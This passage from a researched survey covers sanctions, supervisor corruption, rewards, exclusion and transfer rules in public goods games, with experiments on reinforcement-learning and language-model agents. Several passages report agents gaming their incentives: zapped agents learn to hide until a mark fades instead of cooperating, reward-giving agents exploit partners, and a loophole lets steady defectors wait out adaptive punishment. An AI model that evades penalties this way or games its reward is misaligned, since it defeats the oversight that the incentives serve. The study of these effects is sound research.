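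Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders often fined the scripted player, who never changed its behaviour, so the fines destroyed earnings without making that player contribute. Fining such a player is worthwhile only if it persuades others to contribute. A leader could stop fining a player who has failed to respond several times, but any player who understood that rule could avoid further fines by ignoring the first few.

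These results differ from Muthukrishna's finding that full transparency helps strong leaders, but the two are hard to compare. Baltaji and Varshney average over strong and weak leaders and over all three values of the MPCR, so their tables cannot show whether disclosure worked in the settings where it helped people in Muthukrishna's study. Their leader also kept the job whatever the record showed, so disclosure gave players no way to stop the corruption it revealed.

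The experiment has other limits. The scripted free rider never varied its offers, and every group used a single model. Players saw all the disclosed information at once, so the researchers could not separate the effect of seeing others withhold contributions from the effect of seeing the leader forgive them. They suggest testing selective disclosure. For example, publishing the leader's decisions but not individual contributions might expose favouritism without showing players that others free ride.

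### Who monitors the monitor

Each remedy so far needs an authority to pay the referee's fee, enforce the cap on fines or act on the published record, and that authority may be corrupt too. Alam and Rai call this a second-order cooperation dilemma. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing institutions, made it the subject of his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If every guardian needs another, the chain never ends. Hurwicz considered that it might end with people who enforce the rules for ethical reasons, but self-interested agents don't act for those reasons.

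The watcher at the next level can at least be much less vigilant. Suppose a supervisor earns a wage $w$ each round, could collect bribes worth $B$, and loses the job with probability $p$ after taking them. With discount factor $\delta$ and no other income after dismissal, honesty pays when

$$w \ge \frac{(1-\delta)}{\delta p}B$$

If $\delta$ is 0.9 and one corrupt round in ten is discovered, a wage of about 1.1 times the bribes is enough. Doubling the rate of discovery, $p$, halves the required wage. In Ling and colleagues' model, the fee must also at least match the bribes, but corruption is never discovered, so $p$ cannot be raised to reduce the fee.

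David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) showed how to motivate a supervisor to check on players when nobody else can see whether the supervisor is checking. The organizer sometimes secretly tells a player to withhold a contribution and pays the supervisor for reporting it. The supervisor cannot tell which players were told to withhold, so the best policy is to report every case.

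In the running example, the organizer might tell a player to withhold in 5 percent of rounds. If checking costs the supervisor one token, a reward of just over 20 tokens for each planted case makes checking worthwhile. The supervisor could also report the player every round without checking, but charging a little over one token for each report the organizer knows to be false makes this unprofitable. Each planted violation reduces the group's total earnings by 12 tokens, so the average cost is 0.6 tokens a round.

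The posting scheme of Alechina and colleagues also relies on a steady rate of violations, but the violators determine that rate. An organizer who plants violations controls it directly.

Planted violations could also expose bribery if the players who withhold contributions on instruction offer bribes too. If half of all offers are tests, a supervisor does better to refuse every offer when getting caught would mean losing more than the bribe is worth. When genuine free riding is rarer, tests make up a larger share of offers, so the penalty can be smaller. The method fails if players tell the supervisor which violations are planted, and it assumes that the organizer is honest.

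Players can also police the supervisor themselves. A penal code like Abreu's needs no final guardian if the players can see what the supervisor did and have some way to respond. There is little evidence on how this works in practice. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) describe their experiment in *Collective Sanction Enforcement* as the first on how punishing enforcers affects third parties' enforcement of sanctions.

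A simpler response is to leave. *Bidirectional supervision* models fair umpires who gradually turn corrupt unless something intervenes, and it proposes letting players supervise their umpires and quit games in which the umpire works against them. The option to quit limits extortion but does not end it. In the running example, a contributor earns 32 tokens under full cooperation and 20 outside the group, so a supervisor can take up to 12 from each of the other players, their entire gain from cooperating, before anyone has a reason to leave.

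## Rewards, exclusion and budget-balanced transfers

A supervisor can pay contributors instead of fining free riders. In the running example, a reward of 12 tokens for contributing everything gives the same incentive as a fine of 12 for withholding. But once all four players contribute, a supervisor who relies on fines collects nothing and spends little, as long as the players believe the threat. A supervisor who relies on rewards has to pay 48 tokens every round, which is as much as the whole group gains by cooperating.

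Rewards aren't limited by what a free rider can pay. If a supervisor checks only one player in four, no fine that a free rider can afford is enough to deter free riding, but a reward of 48 for each contributor checked is, provided the supervisor has the money.

### Rewarding first and punishing later

In 2015, Xiaojie Chen, Tatsuya Sasaki and colleagues modelled an institution with a limited budget for rewards and fines. They recommend "first carrot, then stick", a policy that rewards contributors while they are rare and switches to fining free-riders once contributors are common.

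Switching from rewards to fines saves money. In a group of 100 players with an MPCR of 0.4, for example, each player gains 12 tokens by withholding. Suppose the institution spends one token for every token it gives or takes away. Rewards alone require 1,200 tokens once everyone contributes, and fines alone require the same amount at the start, when everyone withholds. If the institution rewards contributors until they make up half the group and then fines the remaining free riders, it never needs much more than 600. Once everyone contributes, it only has to keep that money in reserve. In the model, this policy established cooperation, and restored it after a collapse, at lower cost and in more conditions than either incentive alone.

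Manh Hong Duong and The Anh Han (2021) looked for the cheapest incentive in finite populations, where cooperation can disappear by chance. They worked out when rewards cost less than punishment, and found that the best amount to spend depends on how strongly people favour the more successful strategy. To set that amount, an institution would therefore need to know how its members learn as well as their payoffs.

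### Rewards between players

Players who reward each other from their own tokens are tempted, as punishers are, to leave the cost to others. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) compared rewards and punishment in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, using 144 students in groups of four. Each token earned its owner 10 cents if kept, or every group member 5 cents if contributed, so a player gained 30 cents by keeping all six tokens.

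After ten ordinary rounds, most groups got a second stage. Each player received six more tokens to keep or spend, and each token spent moved another player's earnings by 10 cents: down in some groups, up in others, and either way in a third set. The remaining groups got the extra money but no second stage. Averages over the nine groups in each condition were as follows:

| Second stage | Contributions, rounds 11–20 | Contributions, round 20 | Earnings per player per round (maximum 180 cents) |
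|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 146 |
| Sanctions only | 59% | 51% | 125 |
| Rewards only | 59% | 20% | 156 |
| Both | 73% | 64% | 156 |

Rewards raised contributions as much as sanctions did over the ten rounds, but the effect of rewards had vanished by the end. Players spent 41 percent of their second-stage tokens on rewards at first and 3 percent in the last round, while spending on sanctions fell only from 31 to 16 percent. With so few groups, only the combination of rewards and sanctions had a clearly statistically significant effect on contributions.

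The rewards were also poorly targeted. The players who contributed most gave the most rewards, so contributors paid for them rather than free riders. Players who contributed far more than the group average received no more than those who contributed just above it. And because the experimenters shuffled the display every round, players could not return a favour to the person who had done it.

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), 192 participants played the running example for 50 rounds without knowing when it would end. Each player kept the same identifying number throughout. After each round, players in one condition could pay 4 tokens to give another player 12, and players in a second could pay 4 to take 12 away from another player. Players in a third condition could do either, and those in a fourth could do neither.

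Four of the 16 groups with no second stage reached full contribution, compared with eight of the ten groups that could punish and eight of the eleven that could reward. Rewarding became more common over time. The lowest-earning group with rewards earned more than the highest-earning group with punishment.

That last result depends a lot on the prices. Each reward added 8 tokens to the group's total earnings, so players could earn up to 56 tokens each with rewards but only 32 with punishment. Groups earned the same share of the maximum in both cases.

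Repeated play explains why rewards lasted. Two players who reward each other each gain 8 tokens a round. One who stops saves 4 tokens once and then loses 8 in every later round, so the exchange is worth keeping at any discount factor above one third. The exchange can also support contributions, because a free rider gains 12 tokens but may lose up to 36 in rewards in the same round. Withholding a reward saves 4 tokens, whereas imposing a fine costs 4, so punishing free riders by withholding rewards creates no second-order free riding.

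The two games do not always stay linked, however. In the one group with rewards where contributions collapsed, three of the six pairs kept rewarding each other.

Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 comparisons from 76 papers. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Both had smaller effects in single-round games (0.32 for punishment and 0.16 for rewards) than in repeated ones (0.87 and 0.81). The gap was wider in public goods games alone (0.74 and 0.34), although only 19 of the comparisons with rewards came from such games. These figures measure cooperation and do not subtract the earnings that punishment destroys, so they do not show which incentive leaves a group better off.

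### Exclusion

A group that controls access to its public good can expel free riders. An expelled player loses as much as if everyone had stopped contributing, so in the running example the certainty of expulsion also deters free riding when the discount factor is at least 0.5. The other members, however, can go on cooperating after an expulsion.

The effect of expulsion on the remaining members depends on how the return from the public good changes with group size. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, three contributors who expel a free rider each raise their earnings from 24 to 32 tokens, because they no longer share the pot with someone who adds nothing. Even selfish players would then carry out a threat to expel. If the MPCR stays at 0.4 instead, the contributors earn 24 either way, and by expelling a free rider who would have reformed, they each miss out on another 8 tokens.

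In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 128 students in groups of 16 for 15 rounds, with a fixed MPCR of 0.2 and 10 experimental dollars each per round. After every round but the last, members saw what each person had given and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the members voted against someone, that player moved permanently to a second group with half the endowment, and each person who had voted for the expulsion paid 0.25 dollars.

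A member of a fully cooperating group earned 32 dollars a round and an expelled player about 5, so the 8 dollars gained by withholding contributions was small compared with the loss from expulsion. Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 percent in the first round to 8 percent in the last. When expulsion was allowed, the same students began at 83 percent and reached 98 percent in round 12.

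These groups expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Groups that had the vote from the start expelled 2.25, and only 1.25 when they played a second time. Every player they removed was the lowest or next-lowest contributor. When fewer than half voted to expel a player, the votes cost nothing and served as a warning, and players warned this way gave more in the next round. Even counting the expelled players, every group with the vote earned more than any group without it.

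Expulsion still cost the remaining members money, because expelled players had given just over 6 dollars on average in their last round with the group. Each departure cost every remaining member about 1.20 dollars a round, nearly five times the one-off voting fee. Contributions also dropped sharply in the final round, when nobody could vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues argue that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust one another.

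Permanent expulsion also makes errors more harmful. If a group has a 1 percent chance of wrongly expelling each contributor in each round, about 40 percent of them will be gone after 50 rounds.

### Transfers that sum to zero

A supervisor can pay for rewards by charging low contributors, which requires no outside money and destroys none. Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed a simple rule for this. Each player receives $b$ times the gap between their own contribution and the average of the others' contributions, and pays if the gap is negative:

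$$T_i = b\left(c_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}c_j\right)$$

The transfers always sum to zero. Added over all players, the first terms equal $b$ times total contributions. The second terms do too, because each player's contribution appears in the averages of the $n-1$ other players, divided by $n-1$ each time.

A player who contributes one more token loses $1-r/n$ in the game and gains $b$ in transfers. Contributing is therefore the best choice, whatever the others do, when

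$$b>1-\frac{r}{n}$$

In the running example, $b$ must exceed 0.6. At $b=0.7$, a player who gives $c$ tokens while the others give an average of $a$ earns

$$20+0.1c+0.5a$$

A lone free rider among three contributors pays 14 tokens and ends with 30, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. The other three receive 4.67 each. The rule also rewards the first player to contribute everything in a group of free riders, who earns 22, compared with 8 under the ordinary rules and 20 for free riding. When everyone gives the same amount, no one pays or receives a transfer.

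Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000), in *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*, tested the rule in experiments. Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, describe one game in which four players each had 50 tokens and each extra token kept was worth less than the one before. A selfish player would give 10 tokens without the transfers and 30 with them when $b$ is two thirds, which raises each player's earnings from 160 to 200, close to the maximum of 205. Across the experiments, which varied group size and payoffs, contributions shifted immediately and strongly towards the efficient level, and the equilibrium predicted behaviour unusually well.

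Bracht and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of players and again found average contributions close to the prediction. They compared the rule with a voluntary scheme, in which players first offer to subsidize each other's contributions. The voluntary scheme also raised contributions, but less predictably.

The voluntary scheme suits pairs better than larger groups. With two players and a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed token costs its owner 0.2 and brings the partner 0.8, so the partner gains by offering a subsidy of just over 0.2. With four players, the token costs its owner 0.6 and brings each of the others only 0.4, so none of them gains by paying the whole subsidy alone, and each would rather the other two paid it.

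### How the alternatives compare with fines

The four approaches differ in what the supervisor has to know, what they cost the group, how open they are to collusion and who can enforce them:

| | Information needed | Cost to the group | Main risk of collusion | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Who fell short, and the gain from withholding | Little once everyone complies, apart from mistaken fines | Free riders bribe the supervisor | Someone able to take a free rider's tokens |
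| Rewards | Who contributed, and the gain from withholding | None if tokens only change hands, but someone must fund them every round | Players reward each other without contributing | Anyone with the money |
| Exclusion | Who fell short | The lost contributions of expelled members | A majority expels whomever it likes | Whoever controls access |
| Falkinger's transfers | Every contribution, and a suitable $b$ | None | Free riders bribe whoever keeps the record | Whoever shares out the pot |

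If all players value the good equally, setting $b=1-1/n$, or 0.75 in a group of four, makes contributing worthwhile at any multiplier above 1, so the supervisor needs to know only the group's size. But Bracht and colleagues warn that choosing $b$ in games with linear payoffs, like the running example, generally requires knowing players' preferences. This becomes a problem when players value the good differently. At $b=0.75$, someone who gets only 0.2 from each token in the pot would still lose 0.05 on every token contributed, even if the others gained far more.

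Mistakes cost contributors less under these transfers than under fines that leave the group. With 80 percent of free riders caught and 10 percent of contributors wrongly recorded as free riders, $b$ has to be about 0.86. A contributor with a false record pays about 17 tokens, the same as the fine in the earlier example. But those tokens go to the other players, so over many rounds a contributor receives as much from others' false records as they pay for their own. With fines that leave the group, the same error rates cost each contributor 1.7 tokens a round on average.

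Players also gain nothing by agreeing among themselves to withhold. Suppose $k$ players want to maximize their joint earnings. One token from any of them is worth contributing when

$$\frac{kr}{n}+b\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}\ge 1$$

The first term is what the $k$ players get back from the pot, and the second is their net gain in transfers. The left side changes linearly with $k$, from $r/n+b$ for a single player to $r$ for the whole group. Both endpoints are above 1 when the rule works for individuals, so every value in between is too.

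A free rider could still collude with the record keeper, since a false record of full contribution would still gain the free rider 12 tokens. However, the recorded contributions would then exceed what is in the pot, and any player who knows the multiplier could detect this from their own share. There are also no fines for the supervisor to keep, so the supervisor has no reason to set $b$ too low to profit from free riding.

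Enforcement is easy if the supervisor pays out the pot. At $b=0.7$, a complete free rider owes $0.7a$ and is due $1.2a$ from the pot, so the supervisor can deduct the charge without taking any of the player's own tokens. Nobody ends up with less than the 20 tokens they could keep by staying out. With a good like clean air, there is no payout to reduce, so the supervisor needs the power to tax.

The rule can also penalize poorer players who contribute everything they have. A player who has only 10 tokens and gives them all, while the other three give 20 each, must pay 7 tokens to those richer players.

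## Penalties among reinforcement-learning agents

The players so far have either calculated how a penalty would affect their payoffs or copied someone who was doing well. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns from its own rewards. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives each possible action a probability, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. A penalty is simply a lower reward, so the agent does not have to know which rule it broke, but it usually takes many penalties to change its behaviour.

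Suppose an agent in the running example contributes all 20 tokens with probability $p=e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$ and otherwise withholds them. If training follows the average reward exactly, each step changes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,(qF-12)$$

The agent therefore learns to contribute when the expected fine exceeds 12, the same threshold as for a calculating player. With certain detection, it learns eight times as fast under a fine of 20 as under a fine of 13. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 25 times smaller at $p=0.01$ than at $p=0.5$, so an established free rider learns very slowly, and an agent that never tries contributing never discovers that it would escape the fine.

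### Clean Up and other sequential social dilemmas

Researchers mostly study penalties among reinforcement-learning agents in small video games called sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating takes a series of moves instead of one choice. In Clean Up, agents on a grid earn a point for each apple they pick. As waste builds up in a river, apples grow more slowly. Any agent can clear the waste, but it has to go to the river and leave the apples to the others. In many versions, agents can also zap each other, which takes points from the target or removes it from play for a while.

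Independent learners, each trained only on its own score, do badly at this cleaning game because the reward for cleaning arrives later and goes to whichever agent is among the apples. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of ordinary learners on a simplified version without zapping. The agents learned to clean, but then competed for the apples and collected significantly fewer than pairs that divided the work.

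Letting agents punish does not by itself stop free riding, because they must also learn to punish. An agent loses time or points as soon as it zaps a free rider, but it benefits only after training has changed the free rider's policy, usually several episodes later. Standard algorithms credit an action only with rewards from the same episode, so they register the loss from punishing but not the benefit. Even an agent that would gain from being the only punisher may therefore never learn to punish. By contrast, zapping a rival who is about to take an apple benefits the agent immediately.

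The target may also learn to avoid the penalty without cooperating. In the version of Clean Up used in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), a first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. The mark fades after 50 steps, and the target loses 10 points only if it is zapped again before then. A marked agent can avoid the loss by staying out of range until the mark fades, and training reinforces hiding as readily as cleaning.

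### Changing the rewards

Early work avoided the punisher's learning problem by having a separate program, controlled by the designer, adjust the agents' rewards. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planner that could give or take up to 3 points from each of two learners after observing their actions. The planner predicted how each adjustment would change the learners' next update and chose adjustments that would raise their combined score.

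They tested three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays more. In Chicken, it pays only against a cooperator, and in Stag Hunt only against a defector. The learners began by cooperating 25 percent of the time and played 4,000 rounds. The table gives the probability that both cooperated at the end, and again 4,000 rounds after the researchers switched the planner off:

| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
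|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation learned under penalties therefore lasted without them only in Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by being the first to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and then, once cooperation was common, switched to punishing defection, which cost almost nothing. The planner learned on its own the "first carrot, then stick" policy that Chen, Sasaki and colleagues had recommended.

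When the planner had to estimate the effects of its payments from samples of play instead of calculating them exactly, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61 percent, and the planner spent over four times as much per round.

Yang and colleagues then gave this ability to the agents themselves instead of a central planner. Each agent had an ordinary policy and a separate network that decided how much reward to give the others. After the recipients had trained on those rewards and played again, training adjusted the giver's network according to whether the giver's own score had improved. This links a reward to its effect in a later episode. In Clean Up, one agent learned to specialize in cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

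In Clean Up, each point an agent gave to another reduced the giver's objective by only 0.0001 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that lose a full point for each point they give. A larger deduction could drive these rewards to zero before the agents had learned what effect the rewards had. The agents also used rewards for their own benefit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an ordinary learner, the agent giving rewards learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating, which left the pair worse off than mutual cooperation would have.

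Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later proposed formal contracts, in which agents agree beforehand to binding transfers of reward that depend on what they do. They proved that, if the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium of the extended game is socially optimal. (The proof concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every threat is credible.)

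In the running example, the four players could agree that anyone who keeps a token pays slightly over 0.2 tokens to each of the others. Keeping a token would then cost more than the 0.6 it gains. If the contract takes effect only when all four sign, each does better by signing, as with the all-or-nothing institution described earlier, and nobody has to pay. Learning also becomes easier, since agents no longer have to discover that punishing benefits them. But something outside the game must observe the breach and transfer the reward.

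### Learning what to punish

Other researchers still let agents punish one another, and asked how a group could learn to punish the right behaviour. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a game with 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry and reduced the value of later berries from 4 points to 1. In some groups, the environment visibly marked any agent that ate the poisonous kind. An agent that zapped another lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the agent that zapped it also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

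The agents first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then became good at zapping marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry. Without the rule, they never learned to avoid it, because the harm came too long after they ate it. Adding a second rule against a harmless berry helped them learn faster by giving them more practice at punishing. In the middle of training, these groups earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost to the extra punishment. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) reached the same conclusion.

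With the bounty, agents had no reason to leave punishing to others. The bounty did not have the bad effects that Alam and Rai found with paid punishers, perhaps because the environment always identified the guilty correctly and agents lost 20 points for shooting an innocent agent.

Vinitsky and colleagues removed both the marks for rule-breaking and the bounty. Their agents saw a public record of who had zapped whom, and each trained a classifier to predict which behaviour the group would punish. An agent received a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval and a larger penalty for zapping otherwise. Groups of these agents earned more than groups of ordinary learners in Clean Up and in a berry-planting game. They did not zap less often, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour.

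The norms were partly accidental. In the planting game, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early chance behaviour had favoured them. This fits Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour. The researchers also had to freeze the classifiers early in training, because otherwise earnings rose and then collapsed. The collapse may occur because, once punishment eliminates free riding, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops predicting that the group will punish it, so free riding returns.

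Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, replaced trial and error with agents that assume everyone follows the same unknown rules and infer which rules best explain what others do. For example, a rule might require agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted. These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions, and the rules persisted as new agents replaced old ones.

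In this system, the designer builds the penalty into each agent's own reward, subtracting it whenever the agent breaks a rule it believes in. If the penalty is large enough, the rules are stable. The approach shows how cooperative agents can learn what a group expects, but a self-interested agent's reward would not include this penalty.

### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

In Vinitsky and colleagues' design, the bonus for punishing can become a goal in itself. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such agents playing a coin-collecting game ended up punishing every action and collecting nothing. The paper's method, APC, gives no bonus for punishing. Each agent uses a fixed formula to determine whom to punish and how hard.

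Each agent first trains a network to predict which action by another agent would reduce its own score most. The network assigns a probability to each of the other agent's possible actions, with higher probabilities for more harmful ones. An action counts as defection if its probability is above average. If four actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.25, so the first two are defections. The intensity of punishment is the action's probability divided by the largest probability, which gives 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The punisher loses the intensity times $c$, and the target loses the intensity times $\delta$.

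The second part is the probability of punishing at all. The agent divides time into windows and checks whether the other agent defected less in each window than before. A window counts as a failure if defection did not fall, or stayed close to its earlier average, unless it was already negligible. In window $m$, the probability is

$$p = 1-\frac{\text{failed windows from } 1 \text{ to } m-1}{m-1}$$

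The windows are numbered from 0, and the first two never count as failures, so the agent punishes every defection in the first three windows. If punishment has failed in three of ten windows, the agent punishes 70 percent of defections.

#### Results

Tang and colleagues proved that APC agents learn to contribute in a repeated public goods game when

$$(n-1)\,\delta > e\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)$$

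The same deterrence condition applies when every other player imposes a fine of $\delta$ on a free-rider. For five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, $\delta$ must exceed 0.1. In simulations, learners reached full cooperation only with a fine of 0.3, or 0.2 when punishers gave up little of their own payoff, which is two or three times the theoretical minimum.

The cost of punishing drops out of the proof because the formula, rather than the learned policy, determines when an agent punishes. The agents cannot learn to leave punishing to others, so APC rules out second-order free riding by design instead of overcoming it.

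They then tested four grid games. In the Coin Game, two agents earn 1 point for any coin, but taking one of the other's colour costs the other 2. In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives all four agents 6 points and costs the one that clears it 4. In Stag Hunt, four agents can hunt hares alone for 1 point or join others to catch a stag worth 10. In Foraging, some of the 12 agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently cuts the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1. The researchers set $c$ equal to $\delta$ and chose a value for each game that would offset the gain from defecting. The scores are group totals averaged over five training runs:

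| Game | $\delta$ and $c$ | Full APC | Untrained predictor | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

APC beat seven other methods. Four were general learning algorithms with an added punishing action, including ordinary independent learners, and three were designed around punishment. The next-best method was D3C, which makes agents share part of their rewards. Its agents also learned to cooperate in the Coin Game and Snowdrift, but did worse than independent learners in Foraging. These scores exclude the losses from punishing and being punished, so they do not measure welfare in the sense used here. The omission probably matters little late in training, when agents seldom defect.

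Nearly all of the benefit came from knowing what to punish. The adaptive probability, which gives the method its name, added almost nothing when the agents played each other. It helped against programs that always defected, because it stopped the agent from losing reward on useless punishment. But it also creates a loophole. By the formula, if an agent keeps defecting at a constant rate, the probability of punishing it falls to 1/2 in the fourth window and 1/3 in the fifth, then towards zero. The ordinary learner that Tang and colleagues tested began to cooperate instead, but a more far-sighted one could learn to keep defecting until punishment became rare.

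The predictor also measures harm to the punisher rather than to the group. The two mostly coincide in these games, but in other settings an APC agent could punish a contributor whose actions happened to harm it.

Punishment was stronger for smaller contributions. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, its intensity was 1 for giving nothing, 0.79 for giving a tenth of the endowment, 0.70 for giving a fifth and 0 for giving everything.

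### Penalties compared with direct control

A designer who controls the agents can also change their policies directly. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), combines penalties with policy changes in a supervisor that logs events, detects sudden changes in behaviour and estimates which agents caused them. The supervisor first deducts reward from the agents responsible and, for repeat offenders, adds a small network that overrides forbidden actions.

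Alqithami's bounded-compromise theorem limits how often violations can occur. After each alarm, the supervisor deducts up to $\lambda$ per step for $H$ steps. If the total $\lambda H$ exceeds $g$, the most a violator can gain in one step, the long-run share of steps with violations is at most

$$\frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H-g}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms. With $\alpha=0.05$, $H=25$, $g=1$ and $\lambda=0.54$, the limit is 10 percent. However, an agent that broke the rule in all 25 steps could gain 25 and lose only 13.5. The proof assumes that such an agent loses overall, which requires $\lambda$ itself to exceed $g$. The correct condition is therefore the familiar one, that the penalty for each violation must exceed the gain from it.

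Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulation runs of a resource-sharing game and a public goods game. The system had fewer violations than a standard learning algorithm in 96 percent of settings, with a median reduction of 11.9 percent, and left welfare almost unchanged. In the public goods game with 50 agents, where contributing less than a set minimum counted as a violation, the violation rate fell from 31 to 27 percent.

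Alqithami's tests of each component contradict the paper's conclusion that local penalties are enough. In the resource-sharing game with ten agents, the violation rate was 52 percent with the standard algorithm, 52 percent with penalties alone, and 41 percent with either overrides alone or the full system. The penalties may have been too small or too brief to change policies that shift gradually. In both games, a simple rule that blocked every forbidden action produced no violations and higher welfare than any learning method. Such a rule requires control over what the agents do and a definition of free riding that a program can check before each action.

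## Language-model agents in public goods games with sanctions

A language model can read about a penalty in its instructions and respond before anyone imposes it, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent usually has to incur the penalty many times before its behaviour changes. In the experiments below, researchers describe the game in a text prompt, ask the model for a decision, and add the result to the next prompt. The model does not train during the game, so its response to free riding depends on its earlier training and the prompt.

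### Choosing a group that punishes

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran the first detailed test of whether models would pay to enforce cooperation. They adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which people gradually moved to a community with sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and shared it among the members.

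Each round, agents received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on each other. Each token spent either added one to another member's payoff or took three away. The prompts explained the rules but did not tell the agents what to aim for.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Earnings lost to punishment |
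|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The last column follows from the others. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so without punishment a group would average 40 tokens each plus 0.6 for every token contributed. Any shortfall from that figure is due to punishment. GPT-4o earned more than Llama-3.3-70B despite contributing five tokens fewer, because it rarely punished. In a single run, the o3-mini agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

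People in Gürerk's experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while the most cooperative models almost exclusively rewarded. Rewards can support contributions if agents give them only to contributors. In a group of seven, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20, so the gain disappears if each of the other six gives every contributor 2.6 tokens and free riders nothing.

The models that did worst were mostly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The o1-mini agents often explained their choices by saying that contributing nothing earned the most. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. Later experiments also show that models without extended reasoning can free ride just as much.

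### When punishment does not deter

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the running example to six sizes of one older model family, Qwen 2.5. Four agents played ten rounds, with or without the chance to spend one token to take three from another player. In experiments with people, this option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Here it lowered them at every size:

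| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that higher contributors received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Human antisocial punishment is partly revenge, but these agents showed almost no tendency to punish after being punished. Some also punished high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

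Even well-aimed punishment might not have worked, because the agents barely responded to earlier rounds and so would probably have ignored past fines too. Without punishment, their contributions stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The 32-billion-parameter model could match others' contributions when Teo asked what it would do if they gave a certain amount, but it did not do this during play.

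Part of the failure may come from the software, which recorded zero punishment when it could not parse an agent's answer. Some intended penalties were therefore never applied. Teo also tested only one family of fairly small models, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable ones.

### Managers, elections and kings

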